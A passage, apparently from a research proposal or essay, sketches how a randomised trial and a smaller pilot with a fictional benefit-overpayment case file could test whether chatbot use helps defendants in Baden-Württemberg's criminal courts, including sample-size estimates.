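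The trial would have to be large, because nobody can stop the leaflet group from using ChatGPT at home. Suppose 30% of people avoid a conviction without a chatbot and 40% with one. If everyone stuck to their assigned group, the researchers would need about 360 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the leaflet group used a chatbot anyway and a tenth of the chatbot group never did, the gap would shrink to four percentage points, and they would need about 2,300 people in each group. Baden-Württemberg's criminal courts deal with more than 100,000 people a year, so the researchers could find enough participants there if the justice ministry agreed.

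Researchers could first run a smaller experiment, giving volunteers a fictional case file about seven days of overpaid benefit. The file would include a note of a phone call that helps the defence and an unanswered letter that could hurt it. Some volunteers would prepare a response with a chatbot and some without, and defence lawyers would mark the responses without knowing who had used one. The lawyers could check whether each volunteer had found the phone note, left out the letter and asked for the case to be discontinued. Researchers could also plant an error in a chatbot answer to see how many volunteers catch it.
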